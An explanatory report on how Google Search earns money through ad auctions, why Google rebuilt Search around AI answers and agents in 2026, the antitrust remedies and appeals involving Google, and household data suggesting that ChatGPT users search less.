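# Why Google rebuilt Search around AI answers in 2026

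## How Google Search made money before AI answers

Google Search is a web search engine that the American company Google has run since 1998. A user enters a query, which can be a few words or a question, and Google returns a page of results from its index, a stored copy of much of the public web. For most of its history, that page consisted mainly of ranked links to other websites, with advertisements above and below them. People make trillions of searches on Google every year for free, and advertisers pay Google instead. In May 2026, Google rebuilt Search around answers that its own AI models write. Both the reasons for that decision and its risks stem from how the older page of links, or classic search, made money.

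Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in $224.5 billion from "Google Search & other" in 2025, or 56% of its $402.8 billion revenue, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with American regulators. Pichai, the chief executive, told investors in the *Q4 earnings call* that it was the first year revenue exceeded $400 billion. The "Google Search & other" figure slightly overstates search revenue because it includes ads in Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store, which Alphabet does not report separately. The group's cloud computing business took in $58.7 billion. Alphabet does not publish a profit for Search alone, but the division that contains it, along with YouTube and Android, made an operating profit of $139.4 billion in 2025. That exceeded the whole group's operating profit of $129.0 billion because Alphabet lost money on its experimental ventures and spent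 heavily on shared AI research.

### From a query to a payment

Google sells search ads by auction. Before anyone searches, a firm that installs boilers, for example, tells Google which searches it wants to appear on, writes a short ad, and sets a bid, the most it will pay for one click. When somebody searches for "replacement boiler", Google runs an auction among the firms that want that search and finishes it before the page loads. According to its help pages, Google does this for every search and holds a separate auction for each place on the page where ads can go, so the ads above the links come from a different auction than those elsewhere.

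Google gives each ad a score, called Ad Rank, so the highest bid does not always win. The score combines the bid with an estimate of the quality of the ad and the page it links to, the likely effect of extras such as a phone number, and the context of the search (the exact words, the person's location, the device and the time of day). An ad must also reach a minimum score to appear. Weighing quality makes commercial sense because advertisers pay only when somebody clicks, so a high bid on an ad that everyone ignores earns Google nothing.

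The winner usually pays less than its full bid. According to Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*, an advertiser pays just enough to clear the minimum score and beat the rival immediately below. Google's example has five advertisers with Ad Ranks of 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5, and a minimum of 40 for a place above the links. Only the first two qualify. The advertiser at 80 pays what it takes to beat 50, and the advertiser at 50, with no qualified rival below it, pays what it takes to reach 40. Below the links the minimum is 8, so the ads at 30 and 10 appear there and the one at 5 does not. Google simplified the example, and in practice a wide gap between two ads can raise the leader's price, but the price of a click still depends on how many other firms want the same searcher and how badly they want them.

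A click for which the advertiser pays is a paid click, and the average price of one is the cost per click. With those two terms, search revenue comes down to four numbers multiplied together:

**revenue = queries × ads shown per query × share of ads clicked × cost per click**

In an invented example, people who want to buy something make 100,000 searches. Google shows two ads on each search, and people click on 5% of the 200,000 ads. Advertisers pay an average of $2 for each of these 10,000 clicks, so Google earns $20,000, or 20 cents a search. Another 900,000 searches are for other purposes, such as checking tomorrow's weather or the spelling of a word. Few firms want to advertise on these, so Google shows one ad for every ten searches. People click on 2% of those ads, and advertisers pay 50 cents a click, so Google earns $900 from 1,800 clicks. In this example, a tenth of the searches bring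 in 96% of the revenue, and the average revenue per query across all one million searches is about two cents.

Alphabet's accounts do not divide search revenue by kind of query, so they do not show the exact proportions. Revenue is lopsided because advertisers bid according to how much they can earn from a click. A boiler firm that makes $1,000 on an installation, and wins one customer from every fifty clicks, can pay up to $20 a click before it loses money. Advertisers cannot make a comparable amount from someone who wants to know when a war ended. Searches with a buying purpose therefore attract more ads, more clicks on each ad and a higher price per click, and these three advantages multiply.

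The accounts give the yearly change in paid clicks, which are the product of the first three factors in the formula, and in cost per click. In 2025 paid clicks rose 6% and cost per click rose 7%, which together produced the 13% growth in search revenue, from $198.1 billion to $224.5 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 the increases were 8% and 4%, according to Alphabet's quarterly filing (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). The accounts don't show why paid clicks rose. People may have searched more, Google may have fitted more ads onto the page, or people may have clicked on a larger share of the ads they saw. The published totals therefore can't show whether revenue per query fell while the number of searches rose.

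### Free pages and paid-for searchers

Google sells the ads, but people come to Search for links to pages that belong to others. Programs called crawlers move across the web and copy the text of websites into Google's index, and Google ranks those copies against each query. A site's owner can turn the crawlers away by adding a few lines to a file on the site. Most commercial sites have let them in because a place in the results brings visitors, known as referral traffic, and the sites earn money from those visitors through ads, subscriptions or sales. Neither Google nor the site pays for the copying or the visits, and no contract sets the terms, so Google has no obligation to send any particular number of people.

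Google could earn from the same visitor twice, because it also sells ads on other companies' websites. That business took in $29.8 billion in 2025, and Google passes most of that money on to the sites. A reader who clicked on an unpaid link might well land on a page with Google's ads.

Google often pays to attract searchers. Browsers and phones come with a default search engine that handles queries typed into the address bar or search box, and many people never change it. Google pays browser companies, phone makers and mobile carriers to be that default. Apple, whose Safari browser comes with every iPhone, is the best-known recipient. Alphabet reports these payments under "traffic acquisition costs", which totaled $59.9 billion in 2025 and also include the money it passes on to websites that carry its ads. Its annual table of costs does not separate the two, but a rough estimate is possible.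 Websites receive "most" of the $29.8 billion earned from ads on their pages. If that means between half and all of it, they received $15 billion to $30 billion, leaving about $30 billion to $45 billion for the partners who supply searchers. Google presumably spends this much because the extra searches earn more in advertising than they cost.

The payments have also brought Google into court. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) restates Judge Amit Mehta's finding that Google illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising through exclusive distribution agreements. His September 2025 ruling on remedies bars Google from paying for exclusivity but, as Near Media's *Court Chickens Out, Bigger Pie, Bottom Ad, EU Blinks* points out, still lets it pay for distribution. According to MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns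 In Judge's Search Remedies*, the judge reasoned that a complete ban on payments could have harmed partners such as Apple.

### AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google had for years put short answers on its results page for sums, weather forecasts and dates. AI Overviews, which go much further, are summaries that a language model (software trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) writes in response to a query. Google places them above the ordinary results, with links to some of the pages that cover the subject. After a trial among volunteers, Google began to release them to everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024. They do not appear on every search. Google tells site owners in *AI features and your website* that it designed them for queries where they add something to the ordinary results.

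In *Generative AI in Search*, Reid (2024), who announced the launch as Google's vice president for Search, reassured advertisers and websites, the two groups that the old page depended on. Ads would keep their own labelled slots. Reid wrote that websites would continue to receive "valuable traffic" and that links inside an AI Overview drew more clicks than the same pages would have drawn as ordinary listings. Reid gave no figures for this comparison, which covers only the pages that an AI Overview links to. It leaves out pages that used to get visits from such searches and now get no link in the summary.

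AI Mode came a year later. It is a form of Search with its own tab, where a written answer replaces the list of links and the user can ask follow-up questions. Google opened it as a test for some paying subscribers on 5 March 2025 and released it across the United States that May. When the test launched, Google's *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode* gave the example of a person who asks how sleep tracking differs between a smart ring, a smartwatch and a tracking mat. On a classic results page, that person would probably look up each device in turn and open several reviews. In AI Mode, a version of Google's Gemini model first makes a plan and breaks the question into subtopics. It searches for all of them at once, in the web index and in Google's own databases of facts and products, and can change the plan based on the results. It then writes a single answer with links. If confidence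 in the answer's quality is too low, the user gets ordinary web results instead.

Google calls splitting one question into many searches "query fan-out". A question can trigger tens, hundreds or even thousands of searches, according to the Google executive Nick Fox, cited in *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026). AI Overviews use the technique too, as a Google search engineer explained in a podcast covered by Search Engine Journal. The model composes its answer from the pages these searches retrieve, rather than relying only on its training, so the answers can include recent news and current prices. This is also why Google still needs other people's websites to produce them. How it picks the pages is less clear. Experiments by the marketing agency DEJAN suggested that AI Mode uses a faster, lower-quality retrieval system than the one behind the ordinary results, but Rijo notes that Google has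 not confirmed this.

### Answers that need no click

A page of links is useful only to someone who clicks on one, so the ads on it compete for a click that the user was going to make anyway. A written answer removes the need to click. The person with the question about sleep trackers may learn enough from three paragraphs to close the page, and then neither the reviewers whose work went into the answer nor the shops that bid on "smart ring" get a visit. Fan-out also leaves fewer places for ads. That person might once have made four or five searches to compare the devices, each with its own results page and ad auctions. Now the software makes the searches, nobody looks at the results pages in between, and any ads have to fit into one answer. That answer also costs more to produce. Alphabet told investors in its annual report that AI products need more computing power than its older ones,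 and that AI Overviews and AI Mode may "monetize differently", with possible effects on revenue growth. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* that by October 2026 Google was naming lower income from AI Mode as one reason why that growth had slowed.

Not every lost click costs Google money. In the invented example, AI answers could take over all 900,000 searches about weather and spelling, and Google would lose at most $900. Websites would bear nearly all of the damage. The greater risk to Google is in the other 100,000 searches, made by people looking to buy something. If the share of ads they click falls from 5% to 2.5%, revenue from those searches falls from $20,000 to $10,000. To recover it, Google would need twice as many of those searches, twice as many ads on each, or advertisers willing to pay $4 per click instead of $2.

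## The May 2026 redesign of Search and the plan that followed

Google still continued with written answers. On 19 May 2026, at I/O, its annual developer conference, it presented a new search box, a direct path from AI Overviews into AI Mode, and the first search agents, programs that keep searching for a user without a new query each time. Reid, the head of Search, told the audience that "Google Search is AI Search through and through," in a speech quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Search Is Dead*. Eadicicco's *Google is making its biggest change to the search bar in years*, for CNN, opened with "Google wants to help you google less", a more modest and more accurate description.

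### What Google announced

Google had last overhauled the search box in 2001, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Miami Herald, and for 25 years it was a slender bar for a few keywords. The new box grows as the user types. It accepts text, images, files, videos and open Chrome tabs, and an AI model suggests ways to phrase or extend the question. 9to5Google's *Google gets 'intelligent' Search box redesign, information agents, mini apps, & more* (2026) describes shortcuts under the box to AI Mode, to a spoken version of Search and to an image maker.

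Google also connected AI Overviews to AI Mode. Previously, users had to choose between the ordinary search box and AI Mode's separate tab. In the new design, they can type a follow-up question directly beneath an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode, which keeps the earlier exchange in view. According to techyes' *Google search ai update io 2026* (2026), Reid said at a briefing that Google wanted to remove the "friction" between the two so that most people wouldn't have to think about where to go.

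The agents were the larger change. Google calls the first kind "information agents". A user describes in ordinary words what to watch for, and the agent plans how to monitor it, including which tools and data it will need, such as Google's live financial data. It then checks for changes and sends a written update with links once the user's conditions are met, as Reid explained in a speech that Time (2026) quoted. It searches blogs, news sites, social media posts and Google's own shopping and sports data. Google's *A new era for AI Search*, the post in which Reid set out the changes, gives the examples of a person who lists every requirement for an apartment and hears only about listings that fit, and another who wants to know when a favorite athlete releases a sneaker. Axios' *Google reinvents search before AI rivals replace it* (2026) adds a music fan who wants to hear about nearby concerts.

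Google Alerts, a free service launched in 2003, already emails people about new pages that contain words they have chosen. An information agent is supposed to do the harder job of judging whether a change meets a condition, and to combine several sources in one message. A user can run several agents at once, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026).

Booking works differently because the user is present. Google's example is a private karaoke room for six people on a Friday night, at a place that serves food late. Search collects current prices and availability and provides links to the businesses, where the user completes the booking. For some services, such as home repair and pet care, the user can ask Google to call businesses on their behalf. Google also announced shopping tools, including a cart shared across its products.

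Search would also write small programs on request, such as a diagram that explains how a watch works or a fitness tracker that uses maps, reviews and the weather forecast. Users could return to the tracker every week. The Gemini app, Google's separate chatbot, got its own agent, Spark, which can work through a user's email and documents in the background.

Much of this was a promise on the day. Google set the following schedule in May, with AI Pro and AI Ultra as the names of its paid plans:

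| Feature | Start | First users |
|---|---|---|
| New search box | 19 May, in stages | Everyone, wherever AI Mode was available |
| Follow-up questions from an AI Overview into AI Mode | 19 May | Everyone, on computers and phones |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, a newer model, as the default in AI Mode | 19 May | Everyone |
| Gmail and Google Photos as sources for AI Mode, if the user connects them | 19 May | Users in nearly 200 countries and territories |
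| Wider booking tools and calls to businesses | Summer 2026 | Everyone in the United States |
| Custom graphics and layouts | Summer 2026 | Everyone, free of charge |
| Information agents | Summer 2026 | AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers |
| Trackers and other "mini apps" | "In the coming months" | AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the United States |

For non-paying users, the redesign initially meant a bigger search box and a shorter route into AI Mode. Google planned to release information agents, the feature that best fits CNN's summary, to subscribers first.

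### One task in the old design and the new

*What I Learned at Google's Big Tech Conference*, from AARP, the American association for older people, gives an example of the kind of question that the larger search box invites. Someone thinking of taking up pottery wants to know whether wheel throwing or hand building is easier to learn, and whether there are classes nearby on Tuesday nights or at weekends.

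On a classic results page, this person has to break the question up. They might search for "wheel throwing vs hand building" and read two articles, then search for "pottery classes near me" and open the websites of five studios. Each site puts its timetable in a different place. Two don't list prices, so the person searches for reviews that mention them. The Tuesday class they like is full, so they come back the following week and look again. In total, they make perhaps five searches and visit eight or nine websites.

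In the new design, the person types the whole question. Search may put an AI Overview at the top of the results page that compares the two methods and mentions some classes, with the ordinary links below. The person asks underneath the overview which classes suit a complete beginner, and the conversation moves into AI Mode. With the booking tools, Search can find prices and available places and link to the studio, where the person pays. If the Tuesday class is full, a subscriber could have an agent watch for a place and send an alert when one opens.

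The software may well run more searches in the second version than the person ran in the first, because of the fan-out technique behind AI Mode. But the person writes only one question, one follow-up and one standing instruction, and Google now does most of the comparing. The person mostly sees studios the software has picked, whereas in the first version they chose which to open from a page of studios. Carolina Milanesi, an independent technology analyst, raised this objection in an NPR report, WNYC's *Ask AI or just Google it?*. Milanesi said that people now get a range of answers and feel in control of which one they take, but expected this to be less true in future, with less clarity about where a recommended product comes from.

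### Why Google wants people to search less by hand

Google's public reasons were about convenience. In its post, Google argued that curiosity "doesn't always fit into keywords", and the old search bar had trained people to compress what they wanted into three or four words and guess again if that failed. In a later Tech Brew interview, *Google exec says link lists aren't going away as search transforms*, Reid divided searching into parts that people enjoy and parts that are "toil", which agents should take over. For example, a person furnishing a home may enjoy looking at lamps for an hour, but probably not checking the same rental listings every morning.

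Agents still seem to conflict with Google's business, which earns money when people look at results pages and click on ads. Suppose a person looking for an apartment searches twice a day for three weeks. Google can sell ads on 42 results pages, all for a kind of search that advertisers value. With an agent, the same person writes one instruction and opens perhaps six alerts, which gives Google seven chances to show an ad instead of 42. Google also has to pay for the agent's computing.

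Part of the answer is that people may search more overall even if each task takes fewer searches. Pichai told the New York Times that people who use the AI features search more often, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Is Changing Its Search Bar for the First Time*. This is plausible because few people would have typed the pottery question into the old bar, and someone who finds that it works may start asking Google things they would once have asked a friend or not asked at all. But people who already searched a lot may have been the first to use the AI features, so the comparison alone does not prove that the features caused the extra searches.

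Longer questions are also more informative. Smith (2026) reports in *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine* that Fox, who helped create Google's search product, told advertisers about shopping for a charger to power a water fountain for cats. It had to be white, flat and USB-A, so an ad for chargers in general would have been useless. If a shopper types all of that into the search box, Google can sell a closer match, though advertisers may not pay enough extra for it.

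The comparison with 42 results pages also assumes that the apartment hunter would otherwise keep using Google. Axios described Google as upending its own core business "before someone else does", with chatbots as the threat. If the apartment hunter uses a rival's agent, Google loses all 42 pages and doesn't get to send the alerts either. On this view, Google wants people to google less by hand only if its own software does the searching instead, a condition that CNN's phrase leaves out.

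The decision to start with subscribers fits this reasoning, although Google did not explain it this way. Subscribers pay whether or not they see an ad, so Google can learn from them how much ordinary searching an agent replaces before it offers agents to everyone else. Starting small also limits the damage from mistakes. Eadicicco notes that Google had worked on agents for years without much success among consumers, largely because the agents were unreliable. Tulsee Doshi, a senior product director at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, told CNN that models had been good enough to be tempting but not good enough to trust fully. An apartment hunter who suspects that the agent misses listings will keep checking by hand, so the agent saves no work.

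### What happened to the links

Many of the first reports went further than the announcement. beSpacific's *Google Search as you know it is over* reprinted the opening of a TechCrunch article with the same title, which declared the era of the "ten blue links" officially over. The passage also said that Google sends users into AI-powered experiences "at times", a qualification missing from the headline. WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* introduced the new Search to public radio listeners as a product meant to answer their question itself "instead of" giving them a list of results.

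Reid's post stated that people would still get "a range of results", and Google had not announced an end to the list of links. The next day the company went further, writing on its news account on X that AI Mode "is not the default experience in Search" and that using the new box does not mean getting only AI features, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google I/O Didn't End SEO. The Risk Is Somewhere Else* (2026) (SEO, or search engine optimization, is the work of making pages rank well). Notebookcheck's *Google responds to concerns that Search is over* (2026) reported that a spokesperson told an editor at The Huffington Post that Google still showed blue links next to AI responses and that people "have to choose to navigate to AI Mode".

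Google shares the blame for the confusion. It spent most of the presentation showing AI Mode and described its product as AI "through and through," so reporters could reasonably take that literally. TechRadar's *This new search box does not mean that you'll only get AI* (2026) found no sign of the usual AI Mode symbol in the demonstration video and concluded that AI Mode was now part of the ordinary search box.

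A query in the new box still led to a results page, often with an AI Overview at the top and ranked links underneath. A "Web" tab removed everything except the links. TechRadar's reviewer asked Google whether people who dislike AI could opt out of the new box and learned that they could not. The reviewer also doubted that many people would scroll past a good summary to the links. Search Engine Journal similarly concluded that Google has kept the links but moved them further from the center of the page and given people fewer reasons to need them. This can be nearly as bad for websites as removing the links.

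Reid has since ruled out removing links altogether. "I don't see any time in which the links go away," she told Tech Brew, and argued that people want AI to get them started on a subject and then the web for other people's expertise and taste. Fox made a similar case to Smith, saying that somebody about to buy a product wants to hear from a person who has used it and knows what broke. Google has an interest in believing this, since its answers depend on those people continuing to publish. The argument is stronger for a product review than for a shop's opening hours, which few people will click through to confirm.

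The first reactions to the redesign were mixed among people who write about search. *The only constant is change* (2026), a post on SearchResearch, a blog about how to search well, responded to the many "slightly panicked" posts about all-AI results by advising readers to relax, because the ordinary results were still there. Steven Levy, a veteran technology journalist, had recoiled from AI Overviews in 2024, but his Wired column *Even If You Hate AI, You Will Use Google AI Search* conceded that they and AI Mode were now "simply better for many things", such as finding one of his own old articles when the blue links failed. Lauren Weinstein, who runs a long-standing mailing list on privacy, was scathing within hours of the announcement. Weinstein's *Google: From most trusted to one of the least* (2026) complains that Google pushes AI on its users while admitting that they can't trust its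 answers.

None of these writers is a typical user. The closest thing to a wider measure in the May coverage is a Pew Research survey cited by Eadicicco. Half of American adults in that survey said the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited. But the survey was about AI in general, and people who are uneasy about AI can still find the new search box useful.

### The roadmap that leaked in November

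Google's plans go well beyond the May announcement. In October 2026 Reid sent some employees a document describing how Search should develop in 2027 and after. Business Insider obtained it and published an account in late November. Schwartz (2026) noted on 30 November, in *Google Search To Become Personal Knowledge Agent*, that Google had declined to comment to Business Insider. Schwartz's article and those in TechSpot and Android Authority all rely on Business Insider's reading of the document, so they don't independently confirm it.

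According to those accounts, Google wants to turn Search into a "personal knowledge agent". It would have details of a user's interests, circumstances, favorite creators and subscriptions, and would provide information without being asked. Eventually it would also act for the user. In an email to staff, Reid described the change as a move "from primarily finding to also doing". The information agents announced in May each watch one topic that the user chooses, whereas the agent in the roadmap would work out what the user needs to hear about "without you having to do any work at all".

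TechSpot's *Google's internal roadmap turns Search into a "personal knowledge agent"* (2026) sorts the requirements into three groups. Google needs AI models that reason and plan better. It also wants material that has been hard to get, such as textbooks and medical content written for experts. And it needs to know far more about the user, including their preferred sources, subscriptions, current projects and third-party apps. The roadmap states, "We cannot build the most personal knowledge agent without knowing you extremely well."

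Google had already begun to collect some of these ingredients. Its Personal Intelligence feature first let paying subscribers connect Gmail and Google Photos to AI Mode, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*. In May, Google dropped the subscription requirement. Once connected, AI Mode can, for example, use a hotel confirmation in someone's inbox when they ask what to do on a trip. In November, TechSpot reports, Google added Google Wallet and Drive, its file storage service, to the apps users can connect. It also announced that AI Mode and the Gemini app would soon share more information about a user's searches.

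Google has stressed that users can choose whether to connect Gmail and Photos. But the agent it plans to build depends on knowing people extremely well, so it will be of little use to those who connect nothing. Google would therefore have a strong commercial reason to press for consent, even if it never makes the connections compulsory. It also plans to let people keep their search history while refusing its use in AI training, according to *Google wants to transform Search into a proactive 'personal knowledge agent'* (McNeal, 2026).

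The roadmap also covers Discover, the feed of recommended articles in Google's mobile app. Google wants AI to drive the feed and update people on subjects they care about, including those that "no one has written about". *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* (Southern, 2026) treats this as the main news for publishers. At present, Discover can only recommend existing articles. The new version could presumably assemble its own updates from sources such as official notices, sports data or social media posts.

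Google has made a start on the "doing" with Spark, an agent introduced in the Gemini app in May and since renamed Tasks. According to TechSpot, it can send emails, call businesses and make purchases. Under the roadmap, Google's mobile apps are the "flagship" products for this approach, and the company hopes they will appeal to young people around the world.

TechSpot takes this as a plan to merge the search engine, the chatbot and the assistant into one system. That would be a change of direction. Earlier in the year, Reid told Tech Brew that the Gemini app and AI Mode had "two different North Stars", with the Gemini app as an assistant for getting things done and AI Mode as a way to find information and reach the web. A Search that sends emails and remembers projects would look much like the Gemini app she described. Under the roadmap, Google could still keep the Gemini app as a separate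 product with many of the same abilities.

Pichai has also described this general direction in public. In an April interview covered by Search Engine Journal (2026), he had already called the future of Search an "agent manager" in which people complete tasks. On the October earnings call he told investors that agents would become "a unifying layer across our products". These statements make the leaked document easier to believe. The main new information in it is the demands for personal data and the plans for Discover.

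Reid did not expect an easy welcome. In an email that McNeal quotes, she wrote that growth was coming at a time of "shifting user sentiment" and mentioned people's "fatigue with low-quality content". It is also uncertain when, or whether, the public will get the agent that the roadmap describes. The headline on Schwartz's article has Search transforming in 2027, but EconoTimes' *Internal Google Roadmap Envisions Search That Learns, Advises and Acts* (2026) points out that the document sets no launch date or release schedule.

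## ChatGPT and the threat to Google's position

OpenAI, the American firm that released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, was the company most likely to replace Google's search business. ChatGPT answered questions in ordinary prose, and within a month the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google's response included Project Magi, which aimed to build generative AI into Search and eventually became AI Overviews.

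At the 2023 trial in the U.S. monopoly case over Google's search business, no witness testified that chatbots were a near-term danger to search engines. When hearings on remedies opened in April 2025, the first witness made that danger central to the case, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Two weeks later, another witness described a fall in searches.

### The Safari testimony

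Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, testified on 7 May 2025 that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen in April for the first time in 22 years. He thought this was probably because people were using AI instead. Apple was also considering adding AI services to Safari as search options.

Alphabet's shares fell 7% that day, a loss of roughly $155 billion in market value, according to Quartz. Fortune reported that they were down as much as 9% at one point and were still about 6% below their pre-testimony price later in the week. Cue had not reported any lost revenue, so investors were lowering their estimates of Alphabet's profits for many years ahead based on one month of data from one browser.

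Google replied that night that it continued to see "overall query growth in Search", including more total queries from Apple's devices and platforms. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Says Google Searches Down On Safari* pointed out that this and Cue's statement could both be true, because iPhone owners can also search in Google's own app or in Chrome. Suppose a group of iPhone owners made 80 searches in Safari and 20 in the Google app one April, then 76 and 28 the next. Their Safari searches would have fallen by 5% while their total rose by 4%.

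Google's reply included no figures. It also did not show whether chatbots were taking searches from Google, because total searches can grow and still be lower than they would have been without chatbots.

Cue's explanation also warrants caution because Google had called him as a witness and Apple had a large stake in the outcome. Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022 for default placement. Evans (2025), a technology analyst, noted that this gave Cue a motive to defend the status quo by presenting the market as already competitive. That motive casts more doubt on his explanation for the fall than on the fall itself. Judge Mehta concluded only that AI products "may be having some impact" on the use of search engines.

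The effect on Google's revenue depended more on which searches moved to chatbots than on how many. Witnesses told the District Court that people did not yet commonly use chatbots for commercial queries, which attract most of the advertising. People also did not use them much to reach a particular website, which is the purpose of nearly 12% of all Google queries. Chatbots were mostly taking searches that attract little advertising, such as those about weather or spelling.

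Nobody at the hearing expected that to last. Pichai testified that "nothing" was "fundamentally different" between commercial and non-commercial queries, and noted that ChatGPT had already launched a shopping feature. Cue expected chatbot companies to move into shopping because it was lucrative. But to recommend a boiler, a chatbot needs a search index or access to shops' databases for current models and prices, and Google had the best index.

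### How the monopoly ruling treated chatbots

Mehta ruled on remedies on 2 September 2025. He rejected Google's argument that the remedies should not help chatbot makers because chatbots lay outside the markets it had monopolized. Chatbots and search engines overlap only in part, since a chatbot can draft a letter and a search engine is better at finding a company's home page. But both can answer questions on almost any subject, so he considered chatbots "a potential threat to Google's dominance". He also pointed out that Google itself had been building generative AI into Search ever since the trial.

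He therefore widened the definition of the rivals the remedies would help. A "qualified competitor" can be a company that makes AI products and plans to compete "in or with" the markets for search or search advertising, if it meets data security standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could all apply.

The government had asked for much more than it got:

| What the government wanted | What the judge decided |
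|---|---|
| Sale of Chrome | No |
| Possible later sale of Android, Google's phone software | No |
| Ban on nearly all payments for search distribution | No, but Google may not pay for exclusivity or tie payments to a default for more than a year |
| Search index data for rivals | In part: one snapshot of certain data |
| Data on how people use Search | In part: certain sets |
| Advertising data for rivals | No |
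| Google's search results and text ads for rivals to show on their own services | Yes, for five years on ordinary commercial terms |
| A screen on which users choose a search engine | No |

The index snapshot is meant to help a rival start building its own index. In the meantime, the rival can license Google's results for up to 40% of its queries in the first year and a smaller share each year after that. Licensing would give a chatbot company a way around the problem with boilers and prices. The judge also extended the ban on exclusive contracts to the Gemini app, so that Google could not use them to win the chatbot market as it had in search.

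The chatbots also helped Google keep its most useful commercial tool, payments for default positions, because they seemed to be serious rivals at last. Mehta agreed that banning the payments could bring about "a much-needed thaw" in the search market. He refused partly because a ban might harm Google's partners and consumers, and partly because letting the payments continue was "more palatable now" than at the end of the trial. Investors had avoided internet search then, but by 2025 companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into generative AI. Mehta hoped that Google would not simply outbid them for default positions if they built something better. He said he was prepared to reconsider a ban if competition didn't return.

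### Where the appeals stand

Mehta entered the six-year final judgment on 5 December 2025, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026 and asked for a pause during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). In May the judge refused to suspend the duties to share data and license results, though Google can ask again. He refused because the sharing was still months away, so nobody could yet show what harm it would do, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026).

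Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole case. In its opening brief of 22 May 2026, Google argues that the judge applied the wrong legal standard at nearly every stage, according to PPC Land (2026). MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's central claim that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". Google argues that Apple and others chose it because it was the best search engine.

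The government has also appealed, seeking the ban on payments. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, argues that Mehta considered the questions in the wrong order. Under a 1961 Supreme Court decision about the chemical company du Pont, a judge must first establish which remedies would restore competition, and may consider hardship to third parties only when choosing among those. Mehta never decided whether competition could return while the payments continued, and the brief notes that he offered only "hope" that it would. The states that joined the case want the same ban. Their filing, covered in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, argues that without it Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

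Google and the Justice Department also disagree about whether the remedy can cover chatbots. Google argues that a court can extend a remedy to a new technology only if the technology helps rivals compete in the monopolized market, as web browsers might have helped rivals of Microsoft Windows, and that chatbots don't help other search engines compete. The Justice Department answers that chatbots can lead people to search engines and also threaten Google directly. It adds that Google had proposed including AI products in the ban on exclusive contracts.

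The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument when the Justice Department filed its brief. Both sides had asked for argument as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so a decision before 2027 is very unlikely. The parties are also still arguing before the lower court about what the order requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google complained the government's proposed measures go beyond the order. Google therefore redesigned Search without knowing whether it would have to give its closest rivals data or could keep paying Apple.

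### How many people use ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI said on 29 September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, presumably most of them on ChatGPT. A month later Alphabet said that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a monthly count also includes people who did not use the service in a given week. For the same service, the monthly count is always at least as large as the weekly count and usually larger.

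A month has just over four weeks, and each of Gemini's billion monthly users was active in at least one of them, so its average weekly audience is between about 230 million and 1 billion. OpenAI's weekly audience is larger, by a factor of between 1.2 and 5 if the two companies define a user in the same way.

Counts of users also don't measure how much each person uses a product. In March 2025, Google estimated that people sent ChatGPT 1.2 billion queries a day, more than eight times the 140 million they sent the Gemini app. The Gemini app has grown a great deal since then, but Google has not published a comparable estimate for 2026.

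### Whether chatbot users search less

A billion people could use ChatGPT every week to write emails without searching Google any less. The best evidence on whether ChatGPT is reducing Google searches comes from clickstream data, which record the websites that households visit.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) follows households before and after they start using ChatGPT and counts their weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo. The number rises briefly, perhaps because people check what the chatbot tells them. It then falls, and 20 to 30 weeks after adoption it is lower by about 39% of the pre-adoption average. ChatGPT may not have caused all of this drop, because households choose when to start using it, and some may do so when their habits are changing anyway, for example when somebody finishes a degree.

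The same study has a second test that depends less on such choices, because it uses a date that households did not pick. On that date, ChatGPT Search, which looks things up on the web before answering, became available to people who used ChatGPT without an account. The study compares those households with households that had been using Gemini, which were also used to AI but gained nothing new that day. Among households with lower prior activity, conventional searches fell by 3.71 a week, or 36%, which implies that they had been making about ten. Among more active households, the estimate was slightly positive but too imprecise to show a clear effect. ChatGPT Search thus seems to replace ordinary searches for some people.

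Two other papers also link chatbot adoption to less use of search. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compares changes in households' browsing up to 2024, using records from the measurement company Comscore, and finds that households that adopted ChatGPT spent a smaller share of their browsing time on search sites. Time is a weaker measure than the number of searches, since people who find things faster also spend less time searching. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which adopting a chatbot cut total searches by roughly 20%, about half the drop in the newer study. The difference may reflect better chatbots, different households or different methods.

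These results are hard, but not impossible, to reconcile with Google's reports that total searches keep growing. If a quarter of households took up ChatGPT and cut their searches by 39%, and all households had searched equally before, the total would fall by about 10%. The other three quarters would have to search 13% more to make up for it. New kinds of search, such as photographing an object with a phone, could supply some of that increase. If the records cover only web browsers, part of the measured fall could also be searches that moved into Google's app, as in the Safari case.

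The clickstream evidence is therefore stronger than Cue's remark, and it supports him. People who start using ChatGPT do seem to use ordinary search less. Most worrying for Google's income, *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* finds patterns consistent with the loss of some product-related searches. In the spring of 2025, witnesses had still described product-related searches as safe.

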